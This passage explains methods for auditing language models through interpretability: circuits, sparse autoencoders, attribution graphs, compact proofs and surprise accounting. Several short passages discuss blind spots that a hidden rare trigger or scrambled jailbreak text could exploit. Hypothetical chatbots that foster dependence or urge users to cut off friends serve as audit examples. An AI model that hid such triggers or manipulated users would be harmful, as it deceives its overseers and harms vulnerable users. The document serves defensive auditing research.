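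The score also depends on the cut-off for how large an effect a feature needs to be included. The same issue arises when researchers prune attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), avoids relying on one cut-off. A discovery method ranks the parts or connections of a network by importance, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of many sizes. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size. MIB scores the method by the area under this curve, which is higher when the circuits perform the task well, and by the area between the curve and a constant 1, which is lower when the circuits match the network.

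Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half of the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. The area under the curve is 1, the same as for a perfect method, but the average distance from 1 is 0.5, so both scores are useful. But both are calculated from faithfulness, so a method that always leaves out the backups can still do well on them.

The choice of reference value for ablation can matter even more. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. If a prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", the model can usually label a new sentence correctly. The score is the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For Qwen3-4B, the margin was 0.55 with labels like "foo" and "bar" and 1.13 with rarer invented words like "zorp" and "quil".

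Gao and Gao left their named heads intact at the last position in the prompt and replaced the output of every other head there. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin fell to between −0.8 and −0.9, so the circuit scored the wrong label higher. Keeping random heads or no heads gave about the same result, probably because the ordinary-text averages were far from the heads' normal outputs on these prompts and gave later layers activations unlike any they usually process. With averages from matching prompts, the named heads clearly beat random ones. The match had to be close, because mixing prompts with different pairs of labels could shift the results by up to 1, nearly twice the margin for "foo" and "bar". Any checklist for reporting circuits should therefore include the reference value.

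Gao and Gao say that, with matched references, 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. When they used replacement outputs from other matching prompts instead of averages, the figures work out to 59% for the rarer words but only 49% for "foo" and "bar". After they added 110 heads, the circuit's margin exceeded the intact model's by 1.26 for the rarer words and 0.89 for "foo" and "bar". They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

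The larger circuit is less faithful, though, by Wang and colleagues' formula. The 79 heads fell short of the intact model's margins by 0.47 and 0.28, and the 189 heads overshot them by larger amounts. Gao and Gao find that the late heads they left out suppress the answer on balance. If the network uses that suppression, a complete circuit should include those heads. The test also left every earlier position in the prompt untouched, so it covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

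Gao and Gao also openly depart from minimality. Ablating one of the heads that read the labels lowers the margin by at most 0.09, but ablating twenty of them together lowers it by 0.74. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. They therefore describe the heads as populations and do not claim that each one is needed. An individual head might still matter once others are removed, as A does once B is removed, but they did not test this.

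### Several explanations can pass the same tests

A perfect score does not rule out other explanations that would score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes whether two inputs differ, like the two-neuron network described earlier, but has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

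They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tested each mapping from algorithm to neurons by swapping activations between runs, as in the earlier example of the network that adds three numbers. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. These mappings are incompatible explanations because they differ in which steps the network computes or where it computes them.

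The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

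Some of these circuits would probably fail a completeness test. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it gave the right answers by itself, which is a test of faithfulness. By that standard {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect, though only {A, B} is complete. Chang and Bergen define a complete circuit as one that contains every relevant part, and a minimal circuit as one that contains only relevant parts. For a given score and ablation method, only one circuit can be both complete and minimal. But we can know which neurons belong in a circuit without knowing what they do, and a complete circuit could still have hundreds of interpretations.

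Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If all the explanations of a network were equally good for prediction and control, we could likewise use whichever was most convenient. But an auditor can't assume they are equally good. Suppose one explanation is that a chatbot urges lonely users to stay, and another is that it urges anyone who writes late at night to stay. Both explanations predict the same behavior for lonely users who write late at night, so the auditor also needs to test lonely users who write in the morning.

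These were toy networks, and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

Researchers can sometimes test whether two models work in the same way without first choosing an explanation of how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then compare activations. If a model's activations are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants, the two models probably share an interpretation. On the indirect-object task, agreement averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method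 depends on the circuits being complete. If a circuit omits a backup head, the researchers may alter that head as though it were irrelevant, and the variant may no longer work in the same way as the original.

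## What feature dictionaries and attribution graphs leave out

A researcher who builds a circuit from attention heads can list every head in the network and see which ones the circuit omits. Features, however, come from a trained dictionary, so anything the dictionary lacks is missing before the search for a circuit begins.

### The error term and loss recovered

The SAE equation for an activation x becomes exact once we add the unexplained remainder, or error:

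x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

The error is an unlabeled list of numbers, as long as x. Its size measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one, but not how much the missing part matters, because a small error in a direction the network relies on can do more harm than a large error in a direction it doesn't use.

To measure the harm, researchers put the rebuilt activation into the network in place of x and see how much worse the network gets at predicting text. They use the *loss*, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. *Loss recovered* compares the damage with what happens when they remove the layer's activation altogether by setting it to zero:

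loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE inserted is 3.3, and the loss with zeros is 10. The SAE has then recovered (10 − 3.3) ÷ (10 − 3.0), or about 96%.

The score is high partly because the baseline is so bad. Setting the activation to zero wipes out the running list of numbers that every later layer depends on. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would have scored 85% while doing the same damage. The damage is also larger than it looks, because raising the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 5% to 3.7%. A developer may need a great deal of training to lower the loss by that much.

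In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations and inserted the reconstructed activations into the model. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some of what GPT-4 learned from the other 90% probably depends on information the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This damage came from reconstructing a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Better dictionaries may do less harm, but a loss-recovered score of 98% doesn't guarantee that little is missing.

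### Structure in the error

If a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error were random noise, an auditor could reasonably ignore it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by fitting a matrix to predict the error from the original activation, then checking its predictions on held-out activations.

A missing feature would make the dictionary's error predictable from the activation x. Suppose the dictionary has no entry for the direction d, which stands for legal French. An activation with 2 units of d leaves an error of 2d, and one with 5 units leaves an error of 5d. A matrix that picks out the part of x along d will predict both errors at least roughly, though other features may overlap slightly with d and make the prediction inexact.

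Engels and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models from Google and Meta. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a similar method usually explained 70–95% of its variance. Larger SAEs had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, widening the dictionary while keeping the number of active entries fixed shrank the part of the error that the matrix could predict but left the unpredictable part about the same. In some other layers, the unpredictable part seemed to shrink a little. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains few missing features and may consist of nonlinear combinations of features, which an SAE might never be able to learn. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable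 part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Restoring either part of the error improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. A larger dictionary probably won't remove the unpredictable part, since Gao and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. Choosing more carefully which entries to activate barely reduced it.

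SAEs of different sizes tend to have large errors on the same tokens. An auditor can therefore record the size of the error at every token and mark the passages that the dictionary covers badly, but this won't show what the dictionary missed there.

### Concepts without an entry

A dictionary can also lack an entry for an ordinary concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, examined which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features in its SAEs. Engels and colleagues summarise the result as showing that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns a feature for it. We should expect this because SAEs are trained to reduce average error with limited dictionary space, and an entry for a common concept reduces that error more than an entry for a rare one.

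Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in every ten billion tokens would have come up about four times. They also used excerpts of only 64 tokens, which could contain the sentence "I have nobody else to talk to" but not a user's growing reliance on a chatbot over fifty messages. If the model represents that reliance in a distinctive way, the SAE's training data contained no example of that representation.

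A network can represent a concept that has no entry of its own in the feature dictionary. The concept may be in the reconstruction error, or the dictionary may represent it through several broader entries. For example, entries for "capital city", "Portugal" and "Atlantic coast" might all be active when the text mentions Lisbon. An auditor who searches the labels for "Lisbon" would then find nothing, although the dictionary contains much of the relevant information.

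Researchers can test a feature dictionary for concepts they expect to find. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single dictionary entry that best predicted the answer to each. They acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The test can't help with an open-ended audit, because someone has to think of a concept before writing a task for it.

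The number of entries is a poor guide to coverage too. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier SAE had 34 million entries, but only 12 million were alive. They count an entry as dead if it hasn't activated in ten million tokens, so an entry for something that happens once in a hundred million tokens would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly. An auditor looking for a rare trigger should probably examine the dead entries before discarding them.

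### Absorption

Sometimes a general feature fails to activate on inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Researchers call this *absorption*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

The penalty that keeps most entries in a feature dictionary inactive can also keep an entry inactive on inputs that fit its label. Suppose a network represents New York as one unit of a "US city" direction c plus one unit of a "New York" direction n, at right angles to c. A dictionary with separate entries for c and n needs both to rebuild the activation, with a total strength of 2. If an entry pointing along c + n replaces the entry for n, the dictionary needs only that entry, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty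 is smaller for the second. The entry for c is still active for Chicago and Boston, so anyone who reads its strongest examples will label it "US city", even though it is inactive for New York.

Because the error is zero in both cases, loss recovered can't detect the problem. Suppose an auditor monitors a feature labelled "lonely user", and the dictionary has a separate entry that combines loneliness with bereavement. The general feature may then be zero for bereaved users. If the auditor concludes from this that the chatbot hasn't represented their loneliness, the auditor will be wrong about some of the users who worry them most.

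Dictionaries can also divide a general concept among many narrow features, which is called *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become narrower as the dictionary grew, so enlarging a dictionary to cover more concepts may make the general ones harder to find. Several researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which are meant to keep general and specific features side by side.

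### High scores on a network that has learned nothing

An SAE can score well even when there is no learned computation to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, which left them unable to predict text, and trained SAEs on these networks. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. To score the labels, they gave passages with certain tokens highlighted to the same language model and asked it which highlights fitted the label.

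In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier study in which the scores differed between trained and random one-layer networks.

The labels carried some information. When Heap and colleagues fed in fresh noise for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation, the scores fell to about chance. A random network still responds to "Tuesday" in a consistent and distinctive way, so an SAE can find an entry that is active on that word. The label for that entry is accurate, even though the network hasn't learned anything about Tuesdays.

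Features in random networks tended to be active on only one or a handful of tokens, even in late layers, while later features in trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing an SAE with one trained on a randomised copy of the model. An auditor could ask a developer for that comparison whenever a dictionary has a high labelling score. Loss recovered is meaningful only for a trained model, because a random network predicts badly whichever activations it uses.

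### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers accepted the problems with dictionaries partly because they thought circuits made of neurons would be far larger than circuits made of dictionary features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not always true.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the output of each MLP. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside it, which gave circuits about a hundred times smaller, and estimated each neuron's effect from gradients more accurately. Together these changes closed the gap with SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do".

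One of these scores was faithfulness. Arora and colleagues call the other completeness, but they measured it by removing the whole circuit at once, and a circuit can pass that test even if it leaves out part of a backup route.

Neurons don't need an error term, because their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output (apart from any constant offset). An explanation that includes all of them therefore covers the MLPs fully. But someone still has to work out what the 200 neurons in a circuit do, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues had some success with this on a task where the model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing them changed the answer. This task has short answers and obvious intermediate steps. It is an open question whether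 a behaviour like encouraging dependence also has a small neuron circuit.

### How to build an attribution graph

A dictionary doesn't show how its features affect one another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to a single output token. They build a graph as follows:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds it, whereas a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
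2. They substitute the transcoder's features for all the MLPs and leave the attention heads in place. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. They run the original model on one prompt and record how far the transcoder's version of each MLP output differs from the real one. They add these differences back as *error nodes*. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, and the factors that rescale activations.
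4. They draw a node for every active feature, every token in the prompt, every error and the most likely outputs. An arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. After the freezing in step 3, the contributions simply add up. If the arrows into a feature carry 4, 2 and −1, its total input is 5.

Without the error nodes, the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

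With the error nodes, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. An auditor learns very little from this, because the error nodes correct whatever the transcoder got wrong, and the features could still work differently from the MLPs they replace. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

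The graphs can still suggest mechanisms for researchers to test. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting their first letters, and from there to "DAG". Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

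Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs on popular models with public weights, so outside auditors can try the method. Training a new transcoder takes more computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

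### Replacement and completeness scores

An error node has no arrows leading into it, so any path traced back to one stops there. The share of influence that comes from error nodes shows how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained. To calculate this share, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and rescale the weights of the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the rescaled weights along each path.

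Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from a feature F and 40% from an error node, while F gets 75% of its input from words in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that we can trace back to the prompt, which is 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most influential nodes comes from something other than an error node. That share is 60% for the output and 75% for F, so the score would be between 0.60 and 0.75.

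For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the attribution graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37, probably because separate transcoders produce longer paths. If 80% of the input at every step is free of error, we can trace 64% of the influence back through two steps but only 41% through four.

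The completeness score doesn't measure circuit completeness. A graph normally shows only the features that were active on its prompt, so a backup that stayed inactive doesn't appear and doesn't lower the score.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the arrows between the remaining nodes, keeping about 98% of the influence. This usually leaves about one node in ten and one arrow in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand to balance readability against the risk of losing important paths.

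The cost of pruning is easy to see for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which should continue with "SG". The scores below count removed nodes as errors:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Suppose a graph has ten nodes with influence shares of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1 percent. The first four total 75% and the first five total 83%, so an 80% threshold keeps five nodes. The published pseudocode would keep only four, because it includes only nodes that fit within the threshold. Both methods drop the 3% node. To keep it, an auditor would have to set the threshold above 95%.

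Suppose the graph explains why a chatbot wrote "stay" in a reply to a lonely user. The five largest nodes might represent the English language, the polite tone, the start of a sentence, the previous word and the choice of a verb. The 3% node might represent the fact that the user has nobody else to talk to. An auditor worried about dependence would find that node the most salient, but the graph ranks nodes only by their influence on one token.

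Feature splitting makes this more likely. Suppose three nodes account for 40, 25 and 17 percent of the influence, and six narrow features that all concern loneliness account for 3 percent each. The first three nodes add up to 82 percent, so the cut removes all six loneliness features. Together, those six account for 18 percent, which is more than the third node that was kept.

### Grouping by hand, and the prompts that worked

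A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine related ones into *supernodes*. In the "DAG" example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so a person has to decide which similarities are relevant. The right groups might be different on another prompt.

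The simplified diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw from their pruned graphs leave out even more. They drop parts that they consider boring but necessary, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition, and they deliberately don't score the diagrams for how much of the behaviour they explain. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to its diagram, which is often what a reader sees.

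Attribution graphs can't adequately explain a model's output on some prompts because the method freezes attention patterns. A graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why an attention head moved it. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction step that led from the second "Aunt" to that name.

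Attribution graphs can also miss the effect of inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a familiar name suppress "can't answer" features. If the model makes up facts about a person it doesn't know, the reason may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. A graph leaves these features out unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

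Error nodes can dominate a graph when the text is unusual. In one test, a user asked for a password-stealing program in scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This seriously limits safety audits, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to use unusual text.

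Anthropic's researchers estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify. The case studies they published are examples where the method worked. Someone developing a method can reasonably choose such prompts, but an auditor investigating a suspicious answer has to work with the prompt that produced it.

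## Explanation length against accuracy

Anyone who prunes an attribution graph has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller one. Some researchers have tried to measure this trade-off by scoring an explanation's length and accuracy together. A good enough scoring method could help an auditor choose between a long, nearly complete explanation and a short, partial one.

### Explanations as proofs

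In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models all work in about the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, so a 40 gets far more attention than a 12. When the other numbers are three 39s, the 40 gets only about half of the attention.

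Each proof guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to check it. Three of them show the range:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Uses part of the mechanism | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Uses the whole mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |

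The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but, like a full trace, doesn't explain it.

The second proof deals separately with where the head looks, what it copies and the route that bypasses it. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model of this kind is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more complicated ones. To cover the input 9, 12, 40, 5, for example, they only need to check inputs that have 40 as the largest number, end in 5, and contain at most one of 9 and 12. The third proof also relies on the fact that attention to a number rises steadily with its size, whatever the last number is.

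A proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so in effect it gives the unexplained parts the most damaging values possible, where an ablation would use neutral ones. A poor explanation therefore makes the guarantee low but never false. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that more closely fitted the simple description of attention. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the models, whose mechanism they had already worked out by ordinary methods.

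The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 effects, each of which raises or lowers the output by 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. A proof that doesn't show they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately simplified the matrices that determine attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious problem for proofs about networks with many layers.

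### Guarantees for one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this build-up by proving something about a single layer. They study *interpretable replacement networks*, their term for SAEs, transcoders and similar stand-ins. They start with a sentence, swap some of its words for synonyms, and record the activation each version produces at one layer. They then take the smallest box that contains all these activations. If the first entry of the activations ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from −1 to 1, the box includes every combination of values within those ranges.

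For an SAE, the algorithm proves that no entry of the rebuilt activation is off by more than δ at any point in the box. For a transcoder, the error is measured against the real MLP's output. The proof is sound, so no point in the box can violate a verified bound, though the true worst error may be much smaller than δ. The same calculation gives a minimum for how many of the 20 strongest features stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

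Ladner and Althoff's evidence that replacement networks do badly is experimental. Despite the paper's title, they do not prove that these networks must fail. After swapping a single word, they searched the box for the point that changed the top 20 features most. On average, about 11 of the 20 features remained for GPT-2's SAEs and about 17 or 18 for Gemma 2's. In their opening example, a question about how to "culture a sample" activates features for cell biology and mold, and a small change to the activation removes them. An auditor who relied on those features would then let the request through. But the search could choose any point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces the point it found. GPT-2 also changed its prediction after 21% of the one-word swaps, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model.

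The guarantees are loose. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer to make its errors easier to bound, which lowered δ by about 90%. The median δ was still around 50, although the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres in their widest direction. They could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. They haven't shown this, and at the sixth layer the box would need to be about five times larger.

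Ladner and Althoff also point out that even a faithful replacement network may have no feature for something unsafe. A small δ limits the effect of such an omission but doesn't rule it out. If δ is 0.5, the SAE could lose a feature that never changes any entry by more than 0.5, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is too strict. ARC prefers to assume that there is no further structure until someone points some out, and to make a best guess on that basis. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, which nobody has proved. For the 10,000 small effects, this approach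 gives a typical total of about 1, which ARC would revise if someone found that the effects were related. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, such estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

To score such an explanation, ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both quantities are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first quantity is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts the explanation has to include.

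ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines them through AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half combines the same inputs through separate gates, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
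|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so the surprise is 1 bit per input, or 256 bits in total. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive, so knowing that the final gate is an OR lowers the surprise to −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.415 bits per input. The last two patterns together show that the bottom half is always the opposite of the top half, just as "not a or not b" is the opposite of "a and b". One half is therefore always true, so the output is always TRUE.

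The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more. A search that required a clear improvement at every step might stop there and miss the full explanation.

The score also works reasonably well for lookup tables. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation shorter than the list, and ARC would accept the list as good enough. If the network follows a rule, an explanation that states the rule should score better than a list.

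### Description length for dictionaries

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply a similar idea to SAEs. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who already has the SAE's dictionary. For each token, you send the number of each active entry and its strength. The *description length* is the number of bits this takes, which is at most about

active entries × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

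An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active on a typical token, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw numbers at the same 7-bit precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. The SAE's description is still the shortest, although the comparison favors the SAE because its reconstruction is only approximate.

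Scoring SAEs by description length can also discourage needless feature splitting. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of tokens. Adding a third entry for the tokens where both occur lowers the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty rewards it. But the description length, counting only whether each entry is on or off, rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. The third entry would shorten the description only if the two features occurred together often enough, for example if they nearly always did.

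Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. The features of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits, and the features of denser ones looked like small fragments of digits. Strokes are probably the most useful, since a person can describe many digits with them.

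A short description can still be useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Description length does not measure whether a person can understand each feature separately, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require this. The explanation of several features is then just their individual explanations put together.

### Explanatory virtues

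Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect a longer list of *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Besides accuracy and simplicity, the list includes these:

- **Fruitfulness:** the explanation predicts data that its author didn't have.
- **Co-explanation:** it accounts for several observations together better than it accounts for each one alone.
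- **Hard-to-varyness:** nobody can improve it with a small edit.
- **Nomologicity:** it appeals to general laws.

Most of these have formulas. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers, or at least fails to raise, the value of

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

If length and accuracy are both measured in bits, this score is ARC's total surprise with the sign reversed. The trade-off between length and accuracy is therefore one of the explanatory virtues, and the others require more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues. By their scoring, the full trace of a computation has none of the three.

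They judge that SAE explanations are easy to vary, because some features have little effect on the model's output and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without much justification. Circuits do badly on co-explanation, since researchers usually study one task at a time. Compact proofs do well on many of the virtues, but nobody has yet scaled them to much larger models.

The list of explanatory virtues doesn't produce a single score, because they can conflict and have no agreed weights. Even simplicity could mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to write down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice between them an open question.

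### Rare triggers

These scores are useful to an auditor only if the explanation that best balances length and accuracy is also the one the auditor needs. This is least likely to be true for behaviour that is rare and harmful.

Suppose a chatbot tells users to cut off their friends whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and this happens once in a sample of ten million conversations. Leaving the trigger out of an explanation and treating the reply as a one-in-ten-million accident adds about 25 bits of surprise over the whole sample. If describing the trigger takes 200 bits, including it makes the total score 175 bits worse, so the better-scoring explanation omits the trigger the auditor was looking for.

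The other measures can also miss rare behavior because they use averages. Researchers compare description lengths at a given average error, which a rarely active entry barely affects. Gross and colleagues prove bounds on average accuracy, but even a very high bound wouldn't rule out sabotage on one of the 16.8 million inputs, because the model could still be 99.99999% accurate.

A larger sample can make the trigger worth describing. If the trigger occurred a hundred times in a billion conversations, describing it would save about 2,500 bits, easily more than the description takes. But an auditor can't count on having a sample that large, and someone who hides a trigger can choose a phrase that users never type by accident, so that describing it saves nothing if it never appears in the sample.

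A defender of these scores can reply that inputs need not count equally. Gross and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely but say their method extends easily to other distributions. An auditor could therefore weight inputs by how much harm a mistake on them would do. If the conversation with the harmful reply counted a hundred times, describing the trigger would save more than 2,000 bits, so including it would improve the score.

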